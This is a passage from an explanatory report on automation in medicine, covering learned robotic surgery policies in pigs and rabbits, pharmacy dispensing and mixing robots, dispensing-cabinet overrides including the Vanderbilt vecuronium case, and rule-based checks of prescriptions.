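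*ImitateCholec* (Hansen, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes the training data, more than 18,000 demonstrations from 34 pig gallbladders, lasting about 20 hours. (*Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips* gives roughly 16,000 demonstrations and 17 hours, perhaps because the team trained on only part of the data.) A surgical resident trained two research assistants, who recorded the demonstrations by teleoperating a research version of da Vinci. They repeated each task many times on the same organ by using clips that did not lock and closing the scissors only partway, then made the real clip or cut on the last attempt. Some demonstrations start from a deliberate mistake, such as a missed grasp, and show how to recover from it.

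The recovery demonstrations are important because one failed task can make the whole phase fail. If each of the 17 tasks succeeded 90% of the time, independently of the others, the robot would complete the phase in only about 17% of attempts (0.9¹⁷). If it could detect each failure and retry once with the same chance of success, each task would succeed 99% of the time and the whole phase about 84% of the time. ZME Science reports that SRT-H corrected itself about six times per procedure, so several of the eight runs would probably have failed without this ability. However, the robot can retry only before the clip locks or the scissors close.

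The team also ran ablations, tests that remove one part of a system to measure how much it contributes. They separately removed the corrective instructions, the instrument cameras, the high-level policy's extra training on corrections made while it was running, and the division into two levels. They concluded that the two-level design made the robot better at recovering from poor positions.

*Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips* reports that the high-level policy correctly predicted the next task 97% of the time and whether a correction was needed 95% of the time, but chose the right correction out of 18 kinds only 70% of the time. A wrong correction doesn't necessarily ruin the operation, because the policy issues a new one three seconds later. In a preliminary comparison, the robot's movements were shorter and smoother than an expert surgeon's, but it took about 41% longer. Both used instruments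 that made the clipping and cutting motions without actually clipping or cutting.

People still did much of the work. Hansen and colleagues report that, before clipping could begin, people used teleoperation to separate the duct and the artery from the surrounding tissue until both were clearly visible. The robot's third arm held the organ still throughout. Whenever the robot needed a new clip or a different tool, it paused for a person to supply it. Hansen and colleagues also excluded about 10% of the organs because the duct and artery crossed or branched abnormally, so the training data contain no examples of these abnormalities, which a surgeon would have to handle.

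The experiment shows that a learned policy can carry out a long series of delicate movements on tissue that varies from one organ to the next. It is much weaker evidence that a robot could find the right duct in a patient, because people had largely done that task before the robot started. Eight successes are also too few to show that failures are rare.

### The rabbit appendectomies

In September 2026, a team in Seoul reported a learned policy that cut tissue in living animals. In *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution*, Yee, Oh and colleagues (2026) tested it on four rabbits, and it completed the removal of the appendix in three. The policy also controlled the electrosurgery, which uses an electric current to cut tissue and seal it with heat. The team believes no learned policy had done this in a living animal before. Several team members work for a company, Rosota.

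Imitation learning in surgery has mostly relied on teleoperated robots, which record the surgeon's movements automatically. Most keyhole surgery is done without a robot, however, and leaves only video as a record. To collect training data from ordinary hand-held instruments, Yee and colleagues built a small device that attaches to the instrument's shaft outside the patient. It records the shaft's rotation, tilt and insertion depth, and how far the jaws are open. A surgeon operated on four live rabbits with these instruments, producing 849 usable demonstrations that lasted 135 minutes in total. In most of them the surgeon rehearsed the cut without current, and only the last attempt in each animal divided the appendix.

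The trained policy is a diffusion policy, which starts from a random movement and refines it several times until it fits the current image and sensor readings. It plans 1.6 seconds ahead but carries out only the first few steps before planning again.

The policy also needs the current phase of the operation as an input. The four phases are approaching and grasping the appendix, lifting it, bringing in the cutting instrument, and cutting. The policy uses only the last 0.2 seconds of images and readings, which is too little to tell whether the appendix still has to be lifted or is ready to cut. The team therefore trained a separate model, the phase predictor, to identify the phase from the video.

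The phase predictor failed during the live operations, agreeing with the surgeon on only 24.6% of the control steps, about the same as picking one of the four phases at random. Yee and colleagues attribute this to the endoscope, whose images differed from those in the training data. In earlier tests on a rabbit cadaver, the predictor had typically jumped to the final phase within about 10 seconds, and by design it could not go back. The surgeon therefore selected each phase by pressing a key. The predictor still supplied two estimates of timing within the phase, and the policy was able to work with those.

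Before each run, the surgeon placed the instruments and checked their positions against those in the demonstrations. The surgeon then handed over control and could take it back at any moment.

| | Rabbit 1 | Rabbit 2 | Rabbit 3 | Rabbit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Completed | Completed | Completed | Stopped at hand-over |
| Time under policy control | 34.2 s | 16.8 s | 14.7 s | None |
| Electrosurgery by the policy | 4.6 s | 3.0 s | 3.2 s | None |
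| Starting readings within the range of the demonstrations | 6 of 6 | 4 of 6 | 4 of 6 | Not reported |
| Largest drift at the entry point | 0.20 mm | 0.21 mm | 0.84 mm | Not reported |

In the fourth rabbit, the team handed over the left arm in an awkward joint position. The robot's controller stops an arm that gets too close to its joint limits, and this safeguard ended the attempt before the policy had moved anything. The surgeon finished by hand. The learned policy did not cause this failure, but it still counts as a failure of the whole system.

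All four rabbits survived the week of follow-up, and the team found no gross abnormality. The cutting instrument's jaws were closed in every reading taken while the policy applied current. Under the policy's control, the shafts stayed within 0.84 mm of their entry points in the abdominal wall, and the system would have aborted at 5 mm. On that day, the instruments exceeded 5 mm only while a person was teleoperating them.

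These are good results, but they cover very little surgery. The policy had control for 66 seconds in total, on one day, and only after the surgeon had made the openings and positioned the instruments. The surgeon also pressed a key to tell it when to move on to the cut, which was a form of prior approval. A working phase predictor could have let the robot make that decision itself, but with the team's predictor it might have tried to cut far too early.

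### Why a lower error can mean a less safe robot

Before operating on live rabbits, Yee and colleagues compared 31 designs for the policy. Researchers usually compare such designs by offline error. They give the policy images and readings from recordings it was not trained on, then measure how far its predicted next movement is from what the surgeon did. This is quick and puts nobody at risk.

The team also ran each design in a physics simulator built from depth scans of a rabbit cadaver. The policy controlled two simulated arms for 16 runs of 15 seconds each. A run counted as a violation if an instrument's shaft strayed more than 10 mm from its entry point. This happens when the robot pushes hard against tissue or drives the instrument into the floor of the scene.

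In the clearest comparison, the team started with a general-purpose image model for the part of the policy that processes images, and varied how many of the model's blocks of layers could change during surgical training.

| Blocks that could change | Offline error | Runs with a violation | Runs that reached and gripped the tissue without a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.152 | 6% | 44% |
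| Last 1 | 0.148 | 19% | 81% |
| Last 2 | 0.146 | 19% | 50% |
| Last 3 | 0.143 | 56% | 38% |
| Last 4 | 0.142 | 69% | 31% |

The offline error falls steadily down the table while the violations rise, so choosing the design with the lowest error would have meant choosing the most dangerous of the five.

The likely explanation is that the policy's mistakes in the offline test don't affect the images it receives. After each prediction, it receives the next image from the recording, in which the surgeon has moved correctly. When the policy controls the robot, its own movement determines the next image. A small error puts the instrument somewhere slightly unfamiliar, the next prediction is a little worse, and the errors can build up until the instrument presses into something. A policy that fits the recordings very closely may still handle unfamiliar images badly. Offline error is also an average,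 so a slip in empty space counts as much as an equally large one beside a blood vessel.

Timing errors in the recordings can also make the offline test misleading, because a policy can match badly timed recordings closely and still move at the wrong moment. In the first version of the recording device, the depth readings lagged about a third of a second behind the rotation and tilt readings. When the team trained a policy without correcting the lag, its offline error improved from 0.148 to 0.138, but it lifted the appendix in only 19% of simulated runs, down from 81%.

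Each design had 16 runs, so 6% is one run and 69% is eleven. The gap between the top and bottom of the table is convincing, but most differences between neighbouring rows are not. The team did not fit the simulated tissue's stiffness to the real specimen. A low violation rate is also not enough by itself, because a robot can avoid violations by doing nothing. The design with no changeable blocks had the fewest violations partly because it never closed its jaws firmly on the tissue.

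Yee and colleagues chose the second design, which had violations in 19% of simulated runs but none in about 18 minutes of control on a rabbit cadaver and none in the live rabbits. They did not test the worse designs on animals, so only the simulator results link lower offline error to less safe behaviour. That link is still a good reason not to treat low error on recordings as evidence that a surgical policy is safe to use.

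### GR00T-H and the shortage of data

SRT-H and the rabbit policy each learned one procedure on one type of robot. Vision-language-action models, which have been successful elsewhere in robotics, learn from many robots and tasks and turn images and a written instruction into movement. These models did poorly in surgery at first. Nelson and colleagues cite an earlier suturing benchmark on which a smaller policy, trained only on the benchmark's data, clearly outperformed several general-purpose models.

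They attribute this mainly to a lack of surgical data. For more than a decade, the standard public dataset held about three hours of demonstrations, and even the SRT-H recordings total only about 20 hours. Nelson and colleagues therefore assembled Open-H-Embodiment, a collection of 780 hours of video with matching records of instrument movement. It comes from more than 50 institutions and 20 types of robot, and ranges from simulations to live clinical procedures. The team then produced GR00T-H by further training GR00T, a general robot model from NVIDIA, the chip company that helped lead the project, on this data.

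On a suturing benchmark, GR00T-H completed the entire task in 25% of trials, while every other model compared scored 0%. In a longer, 29-step test on ex vivo tissue, it averaged 64% success.

With a score of 64%, the model still needs someone ready to step in throughout the task, and it failed even the simpler benchmark three times out of four. If the steps were independent and each succeeded 64% of the time, the chance of completing all 29 without help would be about two in a million. This is only an illustration, because real steps are not independent and a robot or a person can repeat some of them.

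Yee and colleagues also tested GR00T-H in their rabbit simulator after training it further on their own demonstrations. It lifted the appendix in half the runs, but none of the 24 versions saved during training ever closed the jaws on the tissue at the cutting site. The team's own, much smaller policy reached that stage in 81% of runs. The comparison isn't quite even, because GR00T-H was not given the phase of the operation as input and the team had tuned its own design for this task. Still, a large and varied dataset evidently cannot yet replace data from the specific procedure.

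Nelson and colleagues also used the collection to train Cosmos-H-Surgical-Simulator, a model that generates video of the likely result of a given robot movement. Developers could use it to test policies in a closed loop, where each movement affects the next image, an effect that offline error does not capture. The test results would be only as reliable as the model's predictions of how tissue responds, which earlier simulators have had trouble getting right.

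### Detecting a failure as it happens

In the rabbit operations, electrosurgery lasted three to five seconds. That left a supervising surgeon little time to intervene, so it would help if the robot could detect a problem and stop by itself.

The simplest safeguard is a fixed limit on something the robot can measure. The rabbit system had several such limits. It would abort if a shaft moved too far from its entry point, and the joint safeguard stopped the fourth operation. Current could flow only if five conditions held: the policy's signal for current was strong enough, the policy had requested current twice in a row, the jaws were closed, the system was armed, and the operator's interlock allowed it.

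Limits like these are easy to test and do not depend on the policy being right, but they do not check whether the instrument is holding the correct tissue. If a robot gripped a piece of bowel, closed its jaws and began to burn through it, only the operator's interlock could stop it, and that relies on a person noticing.

Another method is to check whether the situation resembles the training data. The surgeon did this at each hand-over by comparing six readings with their range in the demonstrations. In the second and third rabbits, two of the six were out of range, yet both operations succeeded. A rule requiring all six to be in range would have stopped both operations, but a looser rule may let the policy operate in a situation it can't handle. Four animals are far too few to show how strict the rule should be.

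A model can also learn to recognise failures from examples, as SRT-H's high-level policy does when it sets the correction flag. The flag's 95% accuracy is hard to interpret without knowing how often a correction was needed. If the robot needed one at only 5% of the moments tested, a flag that was always false would also be 95% accurate while missing every failure. Developers should report missed failures and false alarms separately, as Yee and colleagues did for electrosurgery. On recordings held back from training, their policy activated the current when it shouldn't have at a rate of 0.019, and failed to activate it when it should have at a rate of 0.032.

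Researchers in robot learning also look for signs of uncertainty in the policy itself. They might generate several movements from the same image and treat wide disagreement among them as a warning. This can work when the policy's outputs vary, but it misses errors that the policy makes consistently. On the rabbit cadaver, for example, the phase predictor settled on the final phase and stayed there, so repeated predictions would have agreed with one another despite being wrong.

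None of these methods replaces the surgeon. Fixed limits catch gross mechanical errors, and learned detectors can catch mistakes like those in their training data. Both could miss an unfamiliar mistake that keeps the instruments within those limits, and only a person who understands the anatomy would have a chance of stopping it.

### The humanoid robots that operated on pigs

As with da Vinci, a senior surgeon at a console controlled the instruments throughout the two pig surgeries by humanoid robots reported in July 2026. No learned policy was involved, although headlines such as ABC News' *Humanoid robots make history, perform 2 surgeries in pigs for 1st time* (2026) may have given the impression that the robots had operated by themselves.

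*In vivo feasibility study of humanoid robots in surgery* (Liang, Thareja and colleagues, 2026) examines whether an inexpensive general-purpose robot could do the physical work of a surgical one. The researchers attached hand-operated keyhole instruments to the wrists of a Unitree G1, a commercially available humanoid. Such a robot could in principle work in an ordinary operating room and do other hospital jobs.

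When the humanoid was commanded to move an instrument tip in a straight line about 94 mm long, the tip deviated by 1.3 mm on average (root mean square). On a circle 80 mm across, the radius was off by 10.4 mm. Surgical robots in clinical use are accurate to about 1 mm when calibrated. The humanoid followed the surgeon's hand with a delay of about 156 milliseconds, slightly longer than the 150 that researchers generally consider acceptable for surgical robots.

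Part of the problem is that a humanoid's arms, unlike da Vinci's, aren't built to pivot around the opening in the patient's body. Its software has to estimate where the opening is from a camera in the robot's head and calculate every movement around that estimate. The estimate kept going out of date because the pig's breathing moved the openings and the robot's base drifted slightly.

This led to repeated interruptions. The team had to position or recalibrate the robot eight times in the first operation and four times in the second. The first operation had two pauses of more than three minutes and seven of less than a minute, while the second had three of the longer pauses and four of the shorter ones. Excluding interruptions, the surgeon spent 56 minutes actively controlling the instruments in the first operation and 32 in the second.

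No clip applier fitted the robot, so the team moved one of its arms aside and clipped the cystic duct by hand with ordinary keyhole instruments. A human assistant handled the camera and held tissue out of the way for most of both operations. A second humanoid took over briefly in the first operation. In the second, some bile spilled and the liver bed bled. The team controlled both problems. The surgeon completed both operations without switching to conventional keyhole surgery.

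In a separate test, 13 surgeons moved small objects between pegs. They took 118 seconds on average with a da Vinci, 560 with the humanoid and 878 with hand-held instruments that had bendable tips. The humanoid thus helped surgeons use awkward instruments but was much slower than a purpose-built robot. The pig operations tested cheaper hardware for teleoperation, and Liang and colleagues did not test whether a humanoid could decide where to cut.

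### Learned policies and human patients

As of early October 2026, there appears to be no published case of a learned policy cutting or sewing tissue in a human patient. In September, Nordqvist (2026) wrote in *Surgical robots are gaining autonomy, but surgeons still run the operating room* that surgeons still control operations in hospitals, and that the next question is which individual tasks machines will safely take on first.

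Surgical assistants' tasks are strong candidates for automation because mistakes in them are usually easier to undo. *An Expertise Transfer Framework For Autonomous Surgical Assistance* describes a system that controlled the surgeon's view throughout entire soft-tissue operations in vivo. It provided a better view than human assistance did, and the people involved reported a lower workload. *Imitation Learning for Robot Assistance in Open Surgery* (2026) evaluates several policies for suture following, in which the robot manages the thread while the surgeon stitches, and reports that this kind of help is feasible. Yee and colleagues mention another group whose policies, trained in simulation, held back tissue, picked up gauze and placed clips in a live animal.

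Mistakes in clipping can do more harm than mistakes in the other tasks. A robot can already place a clip well on a pig's organ, but a clip on the wrong duct can badly injure a patient, so a task's difficulty is a poor guide to how safely a robot can take it over.

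## Machines that pick, count and mix medicines

Pharmacy machines in routine use already fetch and deliver the right box of tablets without a person guiding any movement, because a sealed box keeps its shape and has a barcode that identifies it. The machines do not check whether the prescription suits the patient. Most of the remaining dispensing errors occur when people load the machines, label the stock or bypass the machines altogether.

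### From delivery to hand-over

An original-pack robot stores medicines in the manufacturers' boxes on shelves inside a closed unit, and a mechanical arm moves the boxes in and out. *Robotic Pharmacy Implementation and Outcomes in Saudi Arabia* (Momattin, Arafa and colleagues, 2021) describes two such robots in a private hospital. Each is about 7 m long and holds 12,500 packs, and together they serve ten dispensing desks.

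When a delivery arrives, staff feed the boxes in one by one or tip them into an automatic loader. A scanner reads each barcode, and the software looks up the matching product in a table. The robot puts the box wherever there is room and records its position.

Picking starts when someone prints the patient's label. According to Hospital Pharmacy Europe, the labelling software signals the robot to select the product, which then travels to the desk by conveyor belt or chute. Some robots also label the box. Otherwise, a member of staff labels it, checks it and hands it over.

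If the table links a barcode to the wrong product, the robot will misidentify every box with that code until somebody notices, whereas a technician who takes the wrong box from a shelf makes one error. The robot's stock records will look normal. As with a registration error in a bone-milling robot, only a check against something outside the system, in this case the printing on the box, would reveal the mistake.

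Hospitals can also introduce errors when they apply their own barcodes. *The Introduction of Robotics to an Outpatient Dispensing and Medication Management Process* (Al Nemari and Waterson, 2022) describes a Riyadh hospital where staff put the hospital's barcodes on boxes of generic medicines, so somebody had to match each sticker to the right box. Momattin and colleagues used only manufacturers' barcodes, partly because missing labels are a known cause of error in robotic dispensing. Their loader also read the expiry date from the pack, which removed a step where a person might omit it.

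Split packs cause trouble because the barcode describes a full box. If a patient needs 10 tablets from a box of 28, someone has to open it, and the remaining 18 need a new label or a place outside the robot. Both Saudi hospitals avoided this by giving out whole boxes. *Evaluating the Impact of Drug Dispensing Systems on the Safety and Efficiency* (Ong, Chen and colleagues, 2014) describes machines in Singapore that could pick only complete strips or boxes, so the pharmacy rounded quantities up. The pharmacy stopped rounding up furosemide, which makes the body shed excess fluid, because doctors often prescribed short courses and patients could go home with too much.

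People also bypass the machine. Momattin and colleagues cite an earlier study of technicians in which workarounds rose from 10% to 36% after a filling robot was installed. If someone opens a robot during a breakdown and takes a box by hand, no scan confirms that it is the right one, and the stock record may be wrong afterwards.

### Counters, cabinets and mixing robots

Other pharmacy machines work with loose tablets, single doses or liquids, and the person's part in the work differs for each.

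| Machine | What it handles | How the medicine comes out | Where an error can enter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original-pack robot | Sealed boxes | An arm picks the box in the pharmacy | Wrong barcode link, wrong sticker, split pack |
| Tablet counter or unit-dose packer | Loose tablets and capsules in canisters | The machine counts them into a bottle or seals them in labelled sachets | Wrong tablets in a canister, broken tablets, miscounts |
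| Ward dispensing cabinet | Doses stored close to patients | The cabinet unlocks a drawer and a nurse takes the medicine | Wrong drug in a drawer, wrong choice on the screen, override |
| Mixing robot | Vials, syringes and infusion bags | An arm dissolves, draws up and injects the drug into a bag or syringe | Wrong vial, wrong volume, contamination |

Automated dispensing cabinets have been common in American hospitals for years. *Automated dispensing systems*, by Lehnbom, Oliver and colleagues, reports that 40% of US hospital pharmacies distributed inpatients' medicines from points around the hospital in 2011, and that 89% of those pharmacies used automated dispensing systems.

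Loading mistakes are especially serious in a machine that holds loose tablets. A canister of the wrong tablets can supply many patients before anyone refills it, and the tablets no longer have a box that identifies them. The Singapore machines used cartridges of boxes or blister strips, which are easier to recognise, but a technician still checked every cartridge in two stages. The robot's arm picked from a cartridge only if the cartridge's barcode matched the product that staff had entered. Because the barcode was on the cartridge, only the technician's check could confirm that the right medicine was inside.

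### Why a perfect robot barely changed the error rate

*Robotic dispensing improves patient safety, inventory management, and staff satisfaction* (Rodriguez-Gonzalez, Herranz-Alonso and colleagues, 2019) compares dispensing errors before and after a Spanish outpatient pharmacy installed a pack-picking robot. Before, technicians picked medicines by hand, guided by a barcode system, and made errors in 43 of 3,284 prescriptions (1.31%). Afterwards, the pharmacy made errors in 19 of 3,004 (0.63%).

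The robot could not hold every product, so technicians still picked some by hand. Excluding the prescriptions picked by hand, there were 3 errors in 2,496 prescriptions (0.12%). Subtracting these from the totals leaves 16 errors in the 508 prescriptions picked by hand (about 3.1%), so about a sixth of the prescriptions accounted for 16 of the 19 errors.

Lin, Gamble and colleagues (2024) studied a large American hospital pharmacy in *Evaluating the impact of an automated drug retrieval cabinet and robotic dispensing*. The hospital first added a carousel, a set of rotating shelves that brings the right bin to a person, and then a robot called XR2. The robot's error rate was 0%, and it took over nearly 71% of the workload. Yet the pharmacy's overall error rate fell only from 0.5% to 0.41%.

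The overall rate is a weighted average:

*overall rate = robot's share × robot's error rate + remaining share × error rate of the remaining work.*

If the 71% refers to the same orders as the error rates, the remaining 29% must have had an error rate of about 1.4% (0.41 ÷ 0.29). If that rate had been only 0.5%, the overall rate would have dropped to about 0.15%.

One reason for the gap is that the XR2 replaced another robot as well as human work. The older robot, RobotRx, had filled the carts of single doses for the wards until the hospital retired it when the XR2 arrived. If RobotRx made few errors, it lowered the old average, and people's error rate was above 0.5%. In that case, the XR2 could remove errors only from the work it took over from people.

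Robots also tend to handle the easier products. Staff still handle items that need refrigeration, come in awkward packaging or have to be split, and they may make more errors with these items whether or not the pharmacy uses a robot. Staff might also get less practice at picking by hand, or check less carefully once most items come from a machine. Neither study's totals can distinguish between these explanations.

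A British hospital had a similar experience after linking two robots to its electronic prescribing system. Beard and Smith (2013), in *Integrated electronic prescribing and robotic dispensing*, report zero errors for products dispensed through the linked system, but for the pharmacy as a whole they claim only that error rates did not get worse. In pharmacies like these, a more accurate robot would make almost no difference. They can still reduce errors by moving more products into the robot, as Rodriguez-Gonzalez and colleagues recommend, and by checking hand-picked items more carefully.

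### Observed errors and reported errors

Published dispensing error rates in hospital pharmacies range from 0.015% to 33.5%, according to a review cited in *Statistical process control within the Six Sigma DMAIC framework* (2026), which attributes the variation to a lack of standard monitoring. Part of the variation must come from differences in how researchers count errors.

The Spanish team used disguised observation, in which observers check the work without telling staff what they are looking for. This finds errors that nobody would have reported. The XR2 study counted "prevented" errors, meaning those caught before the medicine left the pharmacy. Its 0% error rate for the robot is good evidence of accuracy, but some errors may have gone unnoticed.

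Other studies rely on staff to report what went wrong. They include the two Saudi studies, the Singapore study and a larger one from Taiwan, *Implementation of Medication-Related Technology and Its Impact on Pharmacy Workflow* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025).

| Study | Machines | Reported errors before, or by hand | Reported errors after, or by machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Al Nemari and Waterson | Two pack robots | 1.00% | 0.24% |
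| Ong and colleagues | Two cartridge robots | 0.27% (monthly median, by hand) | 0% (monthly median, by machine) |
| Momattin and colleagues | Two pack robots | 0.15% | 0.001% |
| Yu and colleagues | Cabinets, barcodes and smart counters | 0.0063% | 0.0014% |

The reported error rate before automation was about 160 times as high in Riyadh as in Taiwan. Pharmacists in Riyadh are very unlikely to be that much more careless, so most of the difference probably comes from what staff report and what each hospital counts as an error. Reported rates therefore can't be used to compare hospitals, and they can show a trend within one hospital only if staff keep reporting errors in the same way.

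Even then, the robot may not have caused the whole drop in errors. In Riyadh the hospital also reorganised the work, and Al Nemari and Waterson suggest that errors fell partly because staff no longer labelled medicines early in the process, where a wrong label could mislead staff at every later step. Both Saudi papers have authors who work for Becton Dickinson, which makes the robots. The Singapore comparison is limited because the machines handled only 21% of the picks, all of them boxes or blister packs, while people also dealt with loose tablets, liquids and suppositories. Of the 1,565 errors that staff caught that year, 1,132 involved the wrong quantity, which was the only kind of error the machines made.

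Yu and colleagues studied more than 126 million medication orders from 2017 to 2023 at a 2,202-bed hospital. Their data on errors came from incidents that staff reported to the hospital's safety database, although they call the study prospective. The hospital introduced dispensing cabinets first, then barcode checks when nurses give medicines, and finally smart counters. At a smart counter, a pharmacist scans the label, a light marks the correct drawer, and only that drawer unlocks.

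The reported rate fell from 0.0063% to 0.0038% with the cabinets and to 0.0014% with the counters. The barcode checks introduced between the two made no significant difference, which is unsurprising because bedside scans happen after the pharmacy has made its error. In every period, at least 97% of the reports were in the mildest category, which covers circumstances that could lead to an error rather than actual errors. Only four reported errors reached a patient in seven years, all after the machines were installed. The fall in reports is large and probably real, but it cannot show that patients received fewer wrong medicines.

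### Robots that mix injections

Many cancer drugs and some antibiotics come as a powder or a concentrate. Someone has to dissolve or dilute the drug, draw up the exact volume for one patient and inject it into an infusion bag, without letting in microbes or spilling a toxic drug. A mixing robot does this inside an enclosure with filtered air. It identifies each vial by barcode or camera and often weighs the vial, syringe or bag before and after each transfer. From the liquid's density it can calculate how much has moved:

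*dose error = (amount delivered − amount intended) ÷ amount intended.*

Weighing doesn't catch every error. Equal volumes of two liquids with similar densities weigh about the same, so weight alone can't distinguish one drug from another. If the robot has dissolved the powder in 10% too much liquid and nobody has corrected for it, a syringe of the right weight will contain about 9% too little drug.

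Robots that mix injectable drugs have made small dose errors in hospital tests. *Performance evaluation of the compounding robot, APOTECAchemo, for injectable anticancer drugs* (Iwamoto, Morikawa and colleagues, 2017) reports mean errors of 0.83% for fluorouracil and 0.52% for cyclophosphamide at a Japanese hospital, both lower than with manual preparation. That test covered only 20 preparations, and one author worked for Loccioni, the robot's maker. *Application of information-intelligence technologies in pharmacy intravenous admixture services* reports errors within 3% for two robots that mix chemotherapy at a Chinese hospital, but the hospital gave them only drugs that had passed tests of volume and dissolving, and people prepared the harder products.

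*Robotic Therapy* compares manual preparation with a robot called I.V. Station for medicines given to newborn babies, who need tiny doses. When six powdered drugs were dissolved, people's median error was closer to zero for every drug, while the robot's median was between 0.9% and 2.8% too high. But the robot's results varied less for four of the six drugs. For ampicillin, its errors ranged from 1.4% to 2.6%, while people's ranged from −7.7% to 6.9%. All the robot's errors stayed within 5%, and a steady error of 2% is usually preferable to a more variable one because engineers can correct it by calibration.

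Few studies compare how often robots and people make preparations that fail accuracy tests. The review *Evaluation of Robotic Systems on Cytotoxic Drug Preparation* found seven studies that measured a robot's accuracy, but only two compared it with manual work. In one of them, by Seger and colleagues, 12.5% of manual preparations failed the accuracy test, compared with 0.9% of the robot's. *Computer programs used in the field of hospital pharmacy* reports the counts as 23 of 184 by hand and 1 of 110 by robot.

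Seger's team also recorded serious medication errors in about 0.7% of both the 1,421 manual doses and the 972 robot doses. With nine errors in one group and seven in the other, the study could have missed a moderate difference. Still, the result suggests that many serious errors arise outside the measuring step, for instance in the order or the choice of drug, where more precise measuring does not help. The robot did reduce events that put staff at risk, from 5.1% of doses to 2.9%.

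These dose measurements don't show whether a bag is sterile. An injection bypasses the body's outer defences, so even a few bacteria in an accurate dose can cause a dangerous infection. The usual test is a media fill, in which the robot prepares bags with nutrient broth in place of the drug, and staff keep the bags warm and look for growth. Even if nothing grows in 300 bags, the true contamination rate could be about 1%. A robot keeps human hands away from open needles, which should help, but people still load the vials and disinfect the enclosure. Iwamoto and colleagues wiped surfaces and bags to look for traces of the cancer drugs, which endanger staff, not for microbes. The case for mixing robots is therefore stronger on dose accuracy and staff safety than on sterility.

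### Ward cabinets and overrides

A ward cabinet automates less than a pack robot. It stores medicines, controls who can open which drawer and records what they take, but a nurse still chooses the drug on the screen and removes it by hand. Normally, the screen lists only medicines a pharmacist has approved for the patient. An override lets the nurse take a drug without that approval. Hospitals need overrides because a patient who stops breathing can't wait for a pharmacist to review an order.

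The best evidence on cabinets comes from Chapuis and colleagues, who compared two French intensive care units before and after one of them received a cabinet. According to *Assessing the Effectiveness of Interventions Implemented by Nurses*, errors fell from 20.4% to 13.5% of opportunities for error in the unit with the cabinet, but only from 19.3% to 18.6% in the other. This comparison makes it less likely that a general improvement explains the fall. The cabinet did not reduce errors that caused harm, although most errors in the study were harmless.

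*Digital Health Revolution in Saudi Arabia* describes another study of cabinets in intensive care, based on reported errors. Errors in giving medicines fell from 0.046% to 0.026%. The starting rate in the French study was more than 400 times as high. That study counted more kinds of error, including mistakes in preparing drugs, but differences in the care itself could hardly explain such a large gap. Staff in intensive care evidently don't notice or report most of their errors.

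### The Vanderbilt case

On 26 December 2017, Charlene Murphey, a 75-year-old patient recovering from a brain bleed at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee, was anxious about lying in a scanner. A doctor ordered Versed, a brand of the sedative midazolam. The nurse, RaDonda Vaught, could not find Versed on Murphey's list in the dispensing cabinet, so she switched to override to search beyond that list and typed "VE". The cabinet searched by generic name, so midazolam did not appear. Vaught took the first drug listed, vecuronium, which paralyses the muscles, including those used for breathing.

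Several things could still have stopped the error. The cabinet displayed warnings. Vecuronium is a powder that the nurse has to dissolve, whereas midazolam comes as a liquid, and the vial's cap carried a warning that it contained a paralysing agent. Vaught did not read the name on the vial, and the scanning area had no barcode reader to check the drug against the patient's order. After the injection, nobody stayed to monitor Murphey's breathing. Staff found her unresponsive about half an hour later and restarted her heart, but she had severe brain damage and died the next day.

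Vaught admitted the mistake at once. The hospital dismissed her and settled with the family, but did not make the required report to regulators. After an anonymous complaint, federal inspectors visited in late 2018 and threatened the hospital's Medicare funding until it agreed to a plan of correction. Prosecutors charged Vaught in 2019, and the state nursing board revoked her licence in 2021. In March 2022 a jury acquitted her of reckless homicide but convicted her of criminally negligent homicide and gross neglect of an impaired adult. The judge sentenced her to three years' probation.

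Prosecutors pointed to the number of warnings Vaught had passed. She said that nurses at the hospital used overrides every day because a new records system had delayed access to medicines. The hospital's medication safety officer testified that staff had fixed those technical problems weeks earlier. Even on the prosecution's account, the cabinet's design was dangerous, because entering just two letters could bring up a paralysing drug in a part of the hospital where routine care did not call for one. Using overrides every day also makes them seem normal to nurses.

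In response, the Institute for Safe Medication Practices, an American non-profit, advised hospitals to require at least the first five letters of a drug's name in a cabinet's override search, to limit which drugs nurses can remove by override, and to extend barcode checks beyond the ordinary wards. Omnicell, one of the two main cabinet makers, added a five-letter search in 2020, but hospitals had to switch it on. Becton Dickinson, the other, said in 2022 that it would make the longer search standard.

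With a five-letter rule, Vaught would have typed "VERSE" and found no match in a list of generic names, which would have given her a reason to look again. The rule does not help a nurse who types the full name of the wrong drug, or who picks up the wrong vial from the right drawer. A barcode check at the bedside could catch both mistakes, and would have flagged vecuronium because Murphey had no order for it.

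## Checking that a prescription is right for the patient

In clinical verification, a pharmacist judges whether a prescription suits the patient. This step is meant to catch orders that would be harmful even if filled correctly, which a barcode check cannot do. Software has done parts of this work for decades by applying fixed rules. Newer programs learn from past orders or read the patient's notes, and an AI system in Utah now recommends whether to renew some prescriptions.

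### What a pharmacist judges

A rule can test part of each question in clinical verification, but the rest depends on facts that may be missing from the patient's record.

| Question | What a rule can test | What the record may lack |
|---|---|---|
| Indication: does the patient have a reason to take this drug? | Whether a recorded diagnosis matches a known use | The reason, if the prescriber never entered it |
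| Dose | Whether the dose is within the range for the patient's age, weight and kidney function | A current weight or a recent blood test |
| Interactions | Whether two recorded drugs appear on a list of dangerous pairs | Medicines from another clinic or a supermarket |
| Allergies | Whether the drug belongs to a family the patient is allergic to | What the reaction was, which may have been only an upset stomach |
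| Duplicates | Whether two drugs do the same job | Whether the patient has stopped taking the older one |
| Does the whole order make sense? | Whether the dose and frequency stay within fixed limits | What the doctor is trying to achieve |

Dosing for kidney function suits a rule well. Many drugs leave the body through the kidneys, so a patient with weak kidneys needs less. Pharmacists often estimate kidney function from creatinine, a waste product in the blood, with the Cockcroft–Gault formula:

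*clearance (mL/min) = (140 − age) × weight in kg ÷ (72 × creatinine in mg/dL),*

multiplied by 0.85 for women. Take two patients with the same creatinine of 1.2. A 30-year-old man who weighs 80 kg has a clearance of about 102, while an 80-year-old woman who weighs 60 kg has one of about 35. Someone glancing at the blood test could easily miss the difference, but a computer will calculate it every time. The answer is only as good as the weight and the blood test that go into it.

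Whether an order makes sense is much harder to reduce to a rule. Patients with rheumatoid arthritis take methotrexate once a week, and taking the same tablets every day can kill them. A rule that blocked all daily orders would prevent this, but some cancer treatments use methotrexate on several days in a row. The rule has to include the diagnosis, and if the diagnosis is missing, somebody has to ask. Pharmacists find many such facts by calling the doctor or talking to the patient, which a program limited to the record cannot do.

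### The San Francisco overdose

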